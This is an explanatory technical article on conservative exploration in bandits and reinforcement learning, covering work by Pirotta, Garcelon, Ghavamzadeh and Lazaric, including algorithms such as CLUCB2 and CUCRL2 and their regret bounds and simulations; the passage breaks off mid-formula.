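# Matteo Pirotta's work on conservative exploration in bandits and reinforcement learning

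## The baseline constraint and the exploration budget

A company that recommends films or products usually has a recommender that works reasonably well. A learning algorithm might find better recommendations, but only by showing people items whose appeal it has not measured, and at first it will probably earn less than the existing system. Conservative exploration is the study of learning algorithms that limit this early loss by trying new actions only while their total expected reward stays above a fixed fraction of what the existing system would have earned.

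Matteo Pirotta joined Facebook AI Research in Paris in 2018 and worked on this problem with his colleagues there, Evrard Garcelon, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Alessandro Lazaric. In 2020 the four published *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Pirotta also co-wrote a 2022 paper on the minimum performance loss that such a constraint can cause.

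The constraint is older than these papers. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrated it with a fictional web company whose manager cannot afford to lose more than 10% of current revenue at any point, because day-to-day operations depend on the cash. An A/B test, the usual practice at internet companies, would respect this limit by showing the alternative to only a small share of visitors, say 10%. But if the two options differ only slightly, the test takes a very long time to tell them apart, and a company that stops early gives up whatever the better option would have earned.

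### Bandits, regret and optimism

The simplest model of the manager's situation is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the learner picks one action, or arm, from a fixed set and receives a noisy reward whose mean depends on the arm. It does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the baseline policy is the existing, trusted one. In a plain bandit, the baseline policy pulls the same default arm every time.

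Regret measures how much reward the learner has lost in total compared with always acting optimally. If μ* is the highest mean reward of any arm and μ(aₜ) is the mean of the arm the learner chose in round t, the regret after n rounds is

R(n) = [μ* − μ(a₁)] + [μ* − μ(a₂)] + … + [μ* − μ(aₙ)].

A learner that keeps making the same mistakes has regret proportional to n. With good algorithms, regret grows like √n or more slowly, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

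Most of the algorithms in this literature explore by optimism. For each arm, the learner uses the rewards seen so far to compute a confidence interval, a range that contains the arm's true mean reward with high probability. It then pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). If that arm is not good, the pull yields data that lower its bound. Optimism does not limit early losses, because an untried arm has a very wide interval and the learner therefore tries it, however poor it turns out to be.

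Pirotta's papers use two richer models. In a linear bandit, each action has d known features, and its mean reward is the inner product of those features with an unknown parameter vector θ*. A click on one thriller therefore helps the learner predict clicks on other thrillers. The features may also describe the user. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action yields a reward and also changes the state from which the learner takes its next action.

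### The constraint

Write aᵢ for the learner's action in round i and bᵢ for the action the baseline would have taken. The conservative constraint is

μ(a₁) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × [μ(b₁) + … + μ(bₜ)], for every t.

The conservative level α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. A smaller α makes the constraint stricter. The manager above would set α = 0.1.

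Both sides of the constraint add up mean rewards, so it depends on what the chosen actions were worth on average, not on the rewards actually received. Revenue can fall below the required level in a bad week without violating it. Because the sums are cumulative, one very poor recommendation is allowed if earlier rounds have built up enough of a surplus. The constraint is demanding because the running total must be high enough at every round t. Wu and colleagues note that earlier algorithms by their co-author Tor Lattimore could meet a similar requirement at a final date, but explored too heavily at the start to meet it throughout.

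The left-hand side is random because the learner chooses its actions using noisy data. Garcelon and colleagues therefore require the inequality to hold with high probability. In the theorems, it holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the designer picks.

A fixed fraction also means the permitted shortfall grows with time. With α = 0.05 and a baseline worth 0.5 per round, a learner could be 250 units behind after 10,000 rounds and still comply. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits expected loss relative to the baseline to an additive amount that grows only logarithmically. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) applies the idea to learners that receive preferences between pairs of items instead of numerical rewards, and scores each item by its probability of beating the best one available.

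### Earning and spending the budget

Wu and colleagues define the budget as the learner's total expected reward so far minus (1 − α) times the baseline's. The constraint is that this budget must not fall below zero.

If α = 0.05 and the baseline arm has a mean of 0.5, the constraint requires an average of 0.475 per round, and each pull of the baseline adds 0.025 to the budget. Pulling an arm whose mean is known to be 0.25 falls 0.225 short of the requirement, so the learner must first have pulled the baseline 9 times (9 × 0.025 = 0.225). If the learner knows only that mean rewards are never negative, it has to assume a mean of 0 to be safe. The possible shortfall is then 0.475, which requires 19 earlier baseline pulls. A learner that knew the first arm's mean would have no reason to pull it, but the comparison shows that not knowing the mean adds 10 baseline pulls.

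A completely unknown arm requires (1 − α)/α baseline pulls, regardless of the baseline's reward. That is 9 pulls when the company tolerates a 10% loss and 99 when it tolerates 1%.

Exploration can also add to the budget. An arm with a mean of 0.6 adds 0.125 per pull, as much as five pulls of the baseline. But the learner cannot rely on that surplus until it has enough data to show that the arm is that good.

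### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses this budget to choose each action in two steps. It first finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as ordinary UCB would. It then computes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after pulling that arm, valuing every past and proposed non-baseline pull at its arm's lower confidence bound. If the estimate is zero or more, the algorithm pulls the optimistic arm. Otherwise it pulls the baseline, which always adds to the budget. As long as the confidence intervals contain the true means, the real budget is at least as large as the estimate, so the constraint holds.

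The lower bound can be very pessimistic. In the simplest version, the interval for an arm after s pulls extends √(2 log(Ks³/δ)/s) on either side of its observed average, where K is the number of alternatives to the baseline. With four alternatives and δ = 0.01, the interval after 100 pulls extends about 0.63 either way, so an arm that has averaged 0.6 still has a lower bound of zero. The test then counts all 100 pulls as earning nothing, and in the example above the learner would need 1,900 baseline rounds to offset them. Wu and colleagues also give a narrower interval that works better in practice.

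They compared the algorithm with a cruder plan, which they call BudgetFirst: play the baseline until the budget could absorb the worst regret that UCB might ever incur, then run UCB without further checks. This satisfies the constraint, but it multiplies the regret guarantee by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), where μ₀ is the baseline's mean. In the running example that factor is 40. For Conservative UCB they proved that, with high probability, the constraint holds in every round and the regret is at most of order

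√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L is a term that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds n. The first part is the ordinary regret of UCB. The price of the constraint is thus something added on, and it soon becomes small beside the √n term unless α is tiny. A lower bound in the same paper puts this close to the best achievable in the worst case.

The proof shows why the constraint adds little regret. In the last round in which the algorithm played the baseline, the test failed, so the gain of about 0.025 from each earlier baseline pull had not yet covered the pessimistic estimate of losses on the other arms. Those losses are bounded. UCB stops pulling an arm that is worse than the best by Δ after roughly 4L/Δ² pulls, which limits the loss from a poor arm. An arm good enough to meet the required average reduces the estimated budget only through uncertainty about its mean. That reduction grows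 like the square root of the number of pulls, while the arm's true surplus grows in proportion to the number of pulls and eventually exceeds it.

All this assumes a known baseline mean, which is plausible for a system that has run for years. Otherwise, the learner can estimate the mean as it goes and use the upper end of the confidence interval to compute the requirement. The regret bound keeps the same order, and the leading constant in the regret added by the constraint rises only from 6 to 7.

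### CLUCB and the linear case

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2017) applied the same two-step rule to linear bandits. Its algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a confidence set of parameter vectors θ that are consistent with the data. It first picks the optimistic action, which is the one with the highest reward under any θ in the set. It then calculates the lowest total reward that any θ in the set allows for all its exploratory actions so far plus the proposed one, and adds the known rewards from the rounds in which it played the baseline. If the sum is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline alone would have earned, CLUCB plays the optimistic action. Otherwise, it plays the baseline's action.

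One θ has to account for the whole history, which is less pessimistic than assuming a separate worst case for each action. On the other hand, CLUCB learns nothing about θ* from baseline rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues left those data out mainly to keep the analysis simple. They do use them in a variant for the case where the baseline's rewards are unknown. (They named that variant CLUCB2, and it is a different algorithm from the CLUCB2 of 2020.)

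They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, CLUCB satisfies the constraint in every round and its regret over T rounds is at most the usual linear UCB bound, of order d√T log T, plus a term that does not grow with T. This term is the regret from playing the baseline, which CLUCB does only a finite number of times. It is larger when α is small, and smaller when the baseline is nearly optimal, because playing a good baseline adds little regret.

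Kazerouni and colleagues present this as a clear improvement on the result of Wu and colleagues, in which the loss from being conservative grows with time. It is an improvement, but the growth it removes is only logarithmic, and a constant can still be very large. The theorem establishes that the conservative phase ends but gives little indication of when. With four features, noise of unit size, α = 0.05, a baseline worth 0.5 and no assumption about how far the baseline falls short of optimal, the upper bound on the number of baseline rounds exceeds 200 million.

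In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, Kazerouni and colleagues (2016) compared linear UCB with CLUCB on 100 actions with four features each, using the tenth-best action as the baseline. Each run lasted 40,000 rounds, and they repeated it 1,000 times. Linear UCB broke the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small, while CLUCB never broke it. CLUCB followed the baseline at first, for fewer rounds when α was larger, and its average regret then converged towards that of linear UCB. Garcelon and colleagues later judged that this opening phase is often much longer than the constraint requires.

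### Offline improvement and constrained MDPs

Two related problems are also described in terms of safety. One is offline safe policy improvement, where the learner has a fixed dataset and no access to the environment. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) train a policy this way and want a guarantee that it will perform at least as well as the baseline that collected the data. The risk there comes from deploying the finished policy, whereas in conservative exploration it comes from the learning itself, though the learner can choose what data to collect. Garcelon and colleagues point out that offline methods often need a baseline that has already explored a good deal, which a company's production system may not have done. Pirotta had worked on the other problem earlier. In *Safe Policy Iteration*, Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues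 (2013) proposed algorithms that at each iteration choose the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the current one, and stop when they find no guaranteed improvement.

The other related problem is the constrained MDP, in which the learner maximises one quantity while keeping others within limits. For example, a driver wants to arrive quickly but also has to stay on the road and under the speed limit. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) makes the same distinction for bandits, between conservative bandits, which protect performance relative to a baseline, and constrained bandits, which work within a separate cost budget.

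Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, observe that conservative exploration can count as a special case of constrained MDPs, in which the constrained quantity is the reward itself and the baseline's performance sets the limit. However, their own algorithms may break the constraints while learning and guarantee that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, whereas a conservative learner must satisfy its constraint from the first round.

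## The 2020 bandit algorithm: a tighter test and a wider choice of actions

Conservative UCB and CLUCB both play the baseline until a pessimistic estimate shows that exploring is safe. To separate the regret added by the constraint from the regret added by the pessimism, Garcelon and colleagues simulated an oracle version of Conservative UCB that checked the constraint using the true mean rewards, which a real learner doesn't know. The oracle still chose arms optimistically from noisy data, and still played the baseline when the exact budget was too small. Its regret was almost the same as that of plain UCB, while the regret of ordinary Conservative UCB was much higher. In this simulation, the constraint itself therefore added very little regret, and most of the extra regret came from baseline rounds that ordinary Conservative UCB played only because it underestimated what it had already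 earned.

Their own algorithm uses a tighter estimate and can choose among more actions. They named it CLUCB2, reusing the name of the 2017 variant. It works for linear bandits, including the special case of the ordinary multi-armed bandit, where they call it CUCB2.

### Estimating past reward from observed rewards

CLUCB estimates the total mean reward of its past exploratory actions as the lowest value that any θ in its confidence set allows. But the constraint depends only on this total, and the learner has already received a reward for each action. The sum of these rewards differs from the total mean reward only by noise.

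The noise terms form what probability theory calls a martingale difference sequence: given everything that happened before a round, the noise in that round is zero on average. The learner's choices depend on earlier noise but not on noise still to come, so the errors tend to cancel even though the learner adapts its choices to the data. A standard result on such sums, Freedman's inequality, gives a limit on the total error. With high probability, after m exploratory rounds it is at most

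ψ(m) = σ√(2mL) + (2/3)L, with L = log(3m²/δ),

where σ measures the size of the noise.

To test an action, CLUCB2 adds the known rewards from its baseline rounds, the observed rewards from all other rounds, and the action's lower confidence bound (or zero if that bound is negative). It then subtracts ψ(m). The action passes if the result is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline alone would have earned.

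CLUCB's test in effect subtracts an amount of order σ√(dm), because the confidence set has to allow for errors in all d components of θ*. The new test subtracts a martingale term of order σ√m, which does not depend on the number of features d. With 100 features, the new deduction is about ten times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Garcelon and colleagues could not prove that the new test is tighter in every case.

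In an ordinary bandit, the martingale test needs fewer baseline rounds because it pools the arms. The earlier example had four alternatives, a baseline worth 0.5, α = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and noise of unit size. Suppose the learner has pulled each alternative 100 times and each has averaged 0.6. Conservative UCB deducts about 63 from each arm's total of 60, so it counts all 400 pulls as zero reward and needs 7,600 baseline rounds to offset them. The martingale test makes a single deduction of about 131 from the combined total of 240. This leaves 109 of the required 190, and the learner needs about 3,200 baseline rounds to make up the difference. The test is still very cautious, since a learner whose arms really are worth 0.6 is 50 above the requirement. With only one arm, the two deductions would be nearly equal.

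Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, dropped the deduction. Their learner compares the rewards it has actually received with the required level, and assumes the next pull will yield zero. This protects the received total, rather than the expected one, with certainty, provided that rewards are never negative and the default arm gives a known, constant reward. A lucky run therefore allows more exploration, which CLUCB2 prevents by subtracting ψ(m).

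### Choosing among all safe actions

Conservative UCB and CLUCB test only the action with the highest upper confidence bound. If that action fails, they play the baseline, from which they learn nothing about the other actions. CLUCB2 tests every action and plays the one with the highest upper bound among those that pass. It plays the baseline only if no action both passes and has an upper bound above the baseline's reward.

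Garcelon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a picture of four arms. To put numbers on it, suppose the baseline is worth 0.5, the required average is 0.475 and the estimated budget is 0.2. The other three arms have these confidence intervals:

| Arm | Interval | Estimated budget after a pull | Algorithm that plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 to 0.95 | −0.175 | plain UCB |
| B | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.075 | CLUCB2 |
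| C | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.245 | a variant that Wu and colleagues suggested |
| Baseline | 0.50 (known) | 0.225 | Conservative UCB |

Arm A looks most promising but fails the test, so Conservative UCB plays the baseline. Wu and colleagues had already noted that a learner could instead play the arm with the highest lower bound, here C, but argued that this would reduce regret by at most a constant factor. Arm C is certainly better than the baseline and builds the budget fastest. But it cannot be worth more than 0.70, while B might be worth 0.85, and the budget is large enough to try B.

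In a linear bandit, choosing by the lower bound has another drawback when the confidence set is narrow in one direction and long in another. Mediocre actions along the narrow direction then have the highest lower bounds only because the learner has measured them well, so it would keep playing them and leave better actions untried.

The wider choice adds little computation, because the learner has to compute upper bounds for every action anyway. The learner also uses it often. In linear simulations with the third-best action as the baseline, CLUCB2 played a safe action that was neither the top action nor the baseline in about 39% of the first 5,000 rounds.

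The benefit of a wider choice depends on how many actions pass the test. In simulations of 200 rounds with an unknown baseline reward, Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, compared a learner that tested only the top action with one that could choose among all passing actions. The wider choice did not raise the average reward. Both learners fell back on the baseline in at least 80% of rounds, so there were seldom many passing actions to choose from. When Cheng combined the wider choice with a tighter test, the share of baseline rounds fell to 0.5% for learners that started with varied data and 12% for those that started with baseline data only.

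*Conservative Dueling Bandits* addresses the same waste of baseline rounds in a setting where users compare two items at a time. Comparing the baseline with itself would yield no information, so the algorithm pairs it with an item chosen to make the comparison informative. The pair is safe because the constraint counts only the better of the two items.

### The regret bound

Theorem 1 of Garcelon and colleagues states that CLUCB2 satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ and that, also with probability at least 1 − δ, its regret after n rounds is at most of order

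d√n + Δₕd²/(αμₗ)².

This bound omits logarithms and factors that depend on the noise and the size of θ*. The d√n term is the usual regret of linear UCB. The other term is the extra regret due to the constraint. Besides d and α, it contains Δₕ, the largest amount by which the baseline's action falls short of the best one, and μₗ, the baseline's lowest mean reward. This term does not grow with n, but it quadruples when α is halved.

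The squares come from a short calculation. Consider the last round in which the optimistic action failed the test, and let m be the number of exploratory rounds before it. In those rounds the learner may have lost up to about c·d√m relative to the baseline, for some constant c, but the constraint also allowed it to lose αμₗ in each. The baseline rounds therefore had to supply at most about

c·d√m − αμₗm.

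This expression reaches its maximum, of order d²/(αμₗ), when m is of order d²/(αμₗ)². Each baseline round contributes at least αμₗ, so there are at most about d²/(αμₗ)² baseline rounds, and each adds at most Δₕ to the regret.

CLUCB2's bound has the same order as CLUCB's but smaller constants. The leading constant in the bound on the number of baseline rounds is about 48 for CLUCB2 and 114 for CLUCB. In the earlier example where CLUCB's bound exceeded 200 million baseline rounds, a reduction of this size would still leave the bound in the tens of millions.

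This comparison assumes that the baseline might sometimes be optimal. If it always falls short of the best action by at least Δₗ, CLUCB's bound improves, because αμₗ + Δₗ replaces one of the two factors αμₗ in the denominator. CLUCB explores only with actions whose upper bound is at least the best action's mean, so its proof can use a gain of Δₗ over the baseline in each exploratory round, apart from estimation error. CLUCB2's proof can't use this gain, because CLUCB2 may play any action whose upper bound is higher than the baseline's reward. This would explain why Du and colleagues list the regret added by the constraint as growing like 1/α for CLUCB and 1/α² for CLUCB2. With α = 0.05 and a baseline reward of 0.5, CLUCB has the smaller bound, ignoring logarithms, once Δₗ exceeds about 0.034.

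Garcelon and colleagues could not prove a larger improvement for several reasons. In the multi-armed case, Conservative UCB already matches the worst-case lower bound up to a logarithm, so no algorithm can do much better on the hardest problems. In the linear case, they point out that the test still values the proposed action by its lower confidence bound, which reintroduces the dependence on the number of features. The calculation above shows a larger obstacle, which is that exploration can still lose reward of order d√m, however tightly past reward is estimated. The proof also includes no benefit from the wider choice of actions. It counts a round in which CLUCB2 plays a safe substitute as a baseline round, because they could not show how often the substitute is better than the baseline. They describe a guaranteed gain only in a special case, where the second-best arm has no noise and the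 learner can play it in place of the baseline.

### Simulations

The evidence that CLUCB2 is better in practice therefore comes from the simulations in the 2020 paper. For the multi-armed case, Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten arms each. They drew the arms' mean rewards at random between 0.25 and 0.75, made all rewards either 0 or 1, and used the fourth-best arm as the baseline. With α = 0.05, they ran each algorithm 40 times on each problem for a million rounds.

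Their main results are for the problem on which the new algorithm improved least on Conservative UCB. There, the martingale test alone reduced regret by 43%, the wider choice alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Playing the safe arm with the highest lower bound, as Wu and colleagues had suggested, was much less effective than the wider choice. The new algorithm had lower regret on all 70 problems, and its average result was close to its best, so the typical reduction was larger than 51%.

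The linear simulations used 30 actions with 100 features each and the sixth-best action as the baseline. On the least favourable of 70 problems, regret fell by 38%, but this time nearly all of the reduction came from the wider choice of actions. The martingale test made no significant difference on that problem, which is surprising because its advantage with 100 features is about tenfold in theory. The authors explain this by noting that CLUCB's confidence set already accounts for correlations between actions. The test did help on average across all 70 problems.

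On that same problem, CLUCB2 did at least as well as an oracle version of CLUCB that checked the constraint exactly but could still choose only between the top action and the baseline. So the loose estimate is not the only avoidable source of regret, though it caused most of the extra regret in the opening simulation.

A third experiment used Jester, a dataset in which 73,421 people rated jokes from −10 to 10. Garcelon and colleagues took 40 jokes and the 19,181 people who had rated them all, and summarised each joke by 35 features. The learner had to learn a new user's taste, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline and a strict α of 0.01. Over 100,000 rounds, CLUCB2's regret, averaged over 100 users, was less than half of CLUCB's.

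The experiment used real ratings, but its rewards were partly simulated. Each reward was the product of the user's and the joke's estimated features plus artificial noise, so the linear model was correct by construction. The experiment therefore cannot show how the algorithm behaves when people's preferences are not linear in the features. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (2025), Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee developed algorithms for non-linear cases.

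### Checking the constraint at intervals

A manager may look at the figures every few days instead of after every customer. Garcelon and colleagues therefore also studied a weaker constraint that applies only at checkpoints spaced T rounds apart. The learner may fall below the required level between checkpoints, as long as it recovers by the next one.

The modified algorithm, CLUCB2T, tests whether the learner could still meet the constraint at the next checkpoint by playing the baseline from the next round on. Each of those baseline rounds would add at least αμₗ to the budget, so the algorithm counts that amount in advance for every round left in the period. When the baseline's reward is constant, this lets the learner play any action in the first αT rounds of the first period. With α = 0.05 and T = 1,000, that is 50 rounds. Even if all 50 earn nothing, playing the baseline in the other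 950 brings the learner to exactly 95% of the baseline's total. In later periods, how much the learner can explore also depends on the estimated budget carried over.

Theorem 2 gives a regret bound that accounts for the free rounds, which guarantee that m, the number of exploratory rounds in the calculation above, is at least αT before any action can fail the test. If αT is past the point where c·d√m − αμₗm peaks, a longer period T lowers the bound on what the baseline rounds must supply. Once T is long enough, that amount is zero and only the ordinary regret of linear UCB remains. For shorter periods, the regret bound is of the same order as in Theorem 1.

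However, with four features, noise of unit size, α = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a baseline reward of 0.5, the theorem begins to help only when checkpoints are billions of rounds apart. Wu and colleagues had proved a lower bound on regret that applies even if the learner has to meet the constraint only in the final round. The two results are compatible because, over such long periods, the part of the lower bound due to the constraint is smaller than the ordinary √n part.

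In simulations, the benefit appeared much sooner. On ten-armed problems lasting 20,000 rounds, the gap in regret between the checkpoint algorithm and plain UCB shrank as T increased. It did not close even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the algorithm still rejected some optimistic arms based on its pessimistic estimates. On the Jester data, checkpoints every 5,000 to 12,000 rounds brought regret closer to that of linear UCB, but the learner fell below the required level early on, as linear UCB did.

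The checkpoints do not have to be evenly spaced. If the learner knows the shortest possible interval between them, it can use that as T. If the intervals are random with a known distribution, it can get a guarantee that holds with high probability. But if a checkpoint may come at any time, or an adversary chooses when, the learner has to satisfy the constraint in every round.

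## Extending the constraint to decisions that change the state

The bandit algorithms rely on an action changing the budget only in the round when the learner takes it, and on the baseline always adding to the budget. Neither holds in an MDP. Suppose a shop's baseline policy earns 0.5 a day while the shop is well stocked. With α = 0.05, the required average is 0.475. Selling the display stock would earn 0.6 today, so it would pass a test based only on today's reward. But the shop would then be empty, and the baseline would earn nothing for the 20 days it takes to restock. The budget would rise by 0.125 on the first day and fall by 9.5 over the next 20, so the learner would need 375 ordinary baseline days to recover.

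A conservative learner in an MDP therefore has to judge whole policies, including the states they lead to. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon and colleagues worked out what the constraint should compare in this setting, then designed algorithms that can check it.

### Gain, bias and ergodicity

The gain g of a policy is its long-run average reward per step. Its bias h(s) is the total amount by which its expected reward exceeds or falls short of the gain because it started in state s. In the shop, the baseline's gain is 0.5. If it starts with an empty shop, it loses 20 days of reward at 0.5 each, so the bias of the empty shop is 10 lower than that of the full one. The span of the bias is the difference between its highest and lowest values, here 10.

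If a policy starts in state s and runs for t steps, its expected total reward is

t × g + h(s) − (the average bias of the state it ends in).

The total therefore differs from t × g by at most the span, however long the policy runs.

Garcelon and colleagues assume that the MDP is ergodic, which means roughly that every policy eventually reaches every state from every other state. A policy's gain then does not depend on the starting state. The shop example violates this assumption because the baseline never empties the shop.

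### Four candidate constraints

The most direct way to extend the bandit constraint is to replace each action's mean reward with the gain of the policy in use. This ignores the transient reward. A policy with a gain of 0.6 would satisfy such a constraint from its first day, even if it earned nothing for its first 20 days.

Comparing the rewards that the learner and the baseline actually receive would avoid this problem, but no algorithm can guarantee the result. Even the optimal policy can fall behind through bad luck. Allowing for luck would require a tolerance of order √t, so the permitted shortfall would keep growing. (In bandits, Du and colleagues could protect received rewards because their default arm paid a known, constant amount.)

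Taking the expectation of both sides of the constraint removes the effect of luck. The learner's side then becomes an average over every run the algorithm might have produced, but the learner observes only one. The learner could estimate this average by simulating itself in a learned model of the MDP, but the error in the simulated total would grow with t because the model does not improve fast enough to offset the longer simulation.

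Garcelon and colleagues therefore take the expectation with the policies held fixed. If π₁, …, πₜ are the policies the learner has actually used, the constraint is

The constraint requires that, for every t, the expected total reward from following policies π₁, …, πₜ be at least 1 − α times the expected total reward from following the baseline throughout: E[r₁ + … + rₜ | π₁, …, πₜ] ≥ (1 − α) × E[r₁ + … + rₜ | baseline throughout].

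The left-hand side is the reward this sequence of policies would earn on average if run again from the initial state. It includes transient reward and averages over random outcomes, and the learner can estimate it from its own data. As in the bandit case, the constraint must hold with high probability. The constraint is not evaluated on the states the learner actually reaches, so a learner that lands in a bad state through an unlikely transition has not violated it.

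### How CUCRL2 tests a policy

Their algorithm for average-reward MDPs, CUCRL2, adds a safety test to UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm that Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. UCRL2 keeps the same policy throughout each episode. Before each episode, it uses the data so far to compute confidence intervals for every reward and transition probability. These intervals define a set of plausible MDPs, and UCRL2 picks the policy with the highest gain in any of them.

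CUCRL2 then evaluates that policy pessimistically, by computing its lowest gain over the set of plausible MDPs and the span of the corresponding bias. If the true MDP is in the set, the policy's expected reward over an episode is at least the episode's length times the pessimistic gain, minus the span. Subtracting the span accounts for the worst state in which the episode could begin.

Write ℓⱼ for the length of episode j, gⱼ and sⱼ for the pessimistic gain and span of its policy, and g₀ and s₀ for the baseline's gain and span, which the learner is assumed to know. Apart from a small numerical tolerance, each past episode contributes

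ℓⱼ × [gⱼ − (1 − α)g₀] − sⱼ

to the estimated budget. The algorithm also deducts (1 − α)s₀ once, because the baseline might have profited from a good starting state.

The proposed episode is harder to assess because its length is not known in advance. UCRL2 ends an episode when it has roughly doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. CUCRL2 therefore adds a rule that an episode may be at most one step longer than the previous one. If the proposed policy's pessimistic gain is below (1 − α)g₀, the test uses the maximum length allowed by this rule. Otherwise it counts no surplus from the new episode. In both cases it deducts the new policy's span. CUCRL2 plays the optimistic policy if the resulting budget is zero or more, and the baseline if not.

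This test differs from the one in the paper's main text, where conditions (13) and (15) omit the factor (1 − α) on the baseline's gain in past episodes. Under those conditions as written, the learner could never build a budget by playing the baseline. The test given here follows from the constraint and agrees with equation (22) in the paper's appendix.

Because of the span deduction, a short baseline episode lowers the estimated budget. In the inventory problem described below, the baseline has a gain of 0.565 and a span of 0.651. With α = 0.05, each baseline step adds about 0.028, so a baseline episode has to last at least 24 steps to offset the deduction. The first episode lasts one step and each later one can be only one step longer than the last, so the estimated budget stays below zero for more than 1,000 steps. A less strict test could merge consecutive baseline episodes and make a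 single deduction for them, since they are one continuous run of the same policy.

Unlike CLUCB, CUCRL2 learns from baseline steps, because any observed transition improves its model. However, it estimates each policy's gain pessimistically when it plays the policy and never updates that estimate. A policy from an early episode, when data were scarce, may therefore count as almost worthless for the rest of the run. Re-evaluating old policies with new data would tighten the test, but the regret proof does not cover this because it needs each estimate to be independent of the noise in later transitions.

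If the baseline's gain and bias are unknown, the learner can use an optimistic estimate of them to set the requirement and a pessimistic estimate to count the reward it collected in baseline episodes. Garcelon and colleagues call this approach very pessimistic.

### The regret bound and its price

They proved that, with high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the constraint at every step and has regret of order √T after T steps, the same rate as UCRL2. In an MDP with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret from the optimistic episodes is of order DS√(AT), ignoring logarithms. The diameter D is the average time needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the fastest policy for the journey. The number of steps spent on the baseline is at most of order

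(D + Υ)√(SAT)/(αg₀) + S²A(D + Υ)²/(αg₀)²,

and each of these steps adds the gap between the optimal gain and the baseline's gain to the regret. Here Υ is the worst-case travel time, which is defined like D but with the slowest policy instead of the fastest.

The second part resembles the linear bandit bound and grows only logarithmically with T. The √T in the first part comes mainly from the span deductions. CUCRL2 runs up to about √(SAT) episodes, each with a deduction of up to Υ. The baseline adds αg₀ per step, so offsetting all the deductions could take Υ√(SAT)/(αg₀) steps. In the bandit algorithms, by contrast, the number of baseline rounds is constant up to logarithmic factors.

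Garcelon and colleagues present this as a sign that conservative exploration is harder in MDPs, but the √T may come from the proof. The proof counts the deductions from the whole run against the budget at the last baseline episode, but only those up to that episode affected the test that failed there. After t steps, the deductions total at most order √t, while the permitted loss grows in proportion to t. By the argument from the bandit case, the last baseline episode then seems to come at a time that depends on T only through logarithms.

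The dependence on Υ is a more serious drawback, because Υ can be vastly larger than D. Suppose an agent moves along a row of ten positions, and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. A policy that heads for the far end reaches it in about 11 steps on average, while one that always heads away from it takes about 545 million. CUCRL2 deducts the spans it computes, which may be much smaller than Υ, but the bound has to cover the worst case.

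UCRL2 avoids Υ because it uses only optimistic values. If one state were worth much more than another, an optimal policy would travel to it in at most about D steps, so the span of the optimistic bias is at most about D. But a pessimistic evaluation is of a particular policy, which may take a very long time to leave a bad state.

### Is ergodicity necessary?

Υ is finite only if every policy can get from any state to any other, which is a stronger assumption than UCRL2's requirement that some policy can. It excludes permanent traps, which are among the states a cautious learner would most want to avoid. In an ergodic MDP, a bad decision can lose a lot of reward, but the learner always recovers eventually. Garcelon and colleagues left open whether conservative exploration without fixed-length episodes needs ergodicity and the dependence on Υ.

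The question still appears to be open. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses fixed-length episodes but still assumes that Υ is at most half the length of an episode.

The closest progress is on constrained MDPs, where *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* (2022) also identifies controlling the span as a key difficulty. Much of this work assumes only that the MDP is weakly communicating, meaning that some policy can travel between any two states, except those that every policy eventually leaves for good. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) explain in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that efficient algorithms had achieved regret of order √T in ergodic MDPs, but a worse T^(2/3) under this weaker assumption.

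*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) closed that gap for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Its algorithm adds a running total of past violations to the state and plans optimistically in the enlarged MDP. But like the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues, it allows violations totaling order √T during learning, so the result does not answer the 2020 question.

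### Episodes of fixed length

The problem is much simpler if the learner returns to a starting state after every H steps, because a bad state can then reduce reward only in the current episode. The constraint is the same as in bandits, except that each action's mean reward is replaced by a policy's value, which is its expected total reward over one episode.

CUCB-VI, the 2020 algorithm for this case, is based on the optimistic algorithm UCB-VI. To find a promising policy, UCB-VI works backwards from the last step of the episode and adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimated reward. CUCB-VI evaluates the chosen policy in the same way but subtracts the bonus, which gives a lower bound on the policy's value. The episode length is known, and the bound doesn't require deducting a span.

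The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. Ignoring logarithms, it is at most of order

H⁵S²A / [αr₀(Δ₀ + αr₀)],

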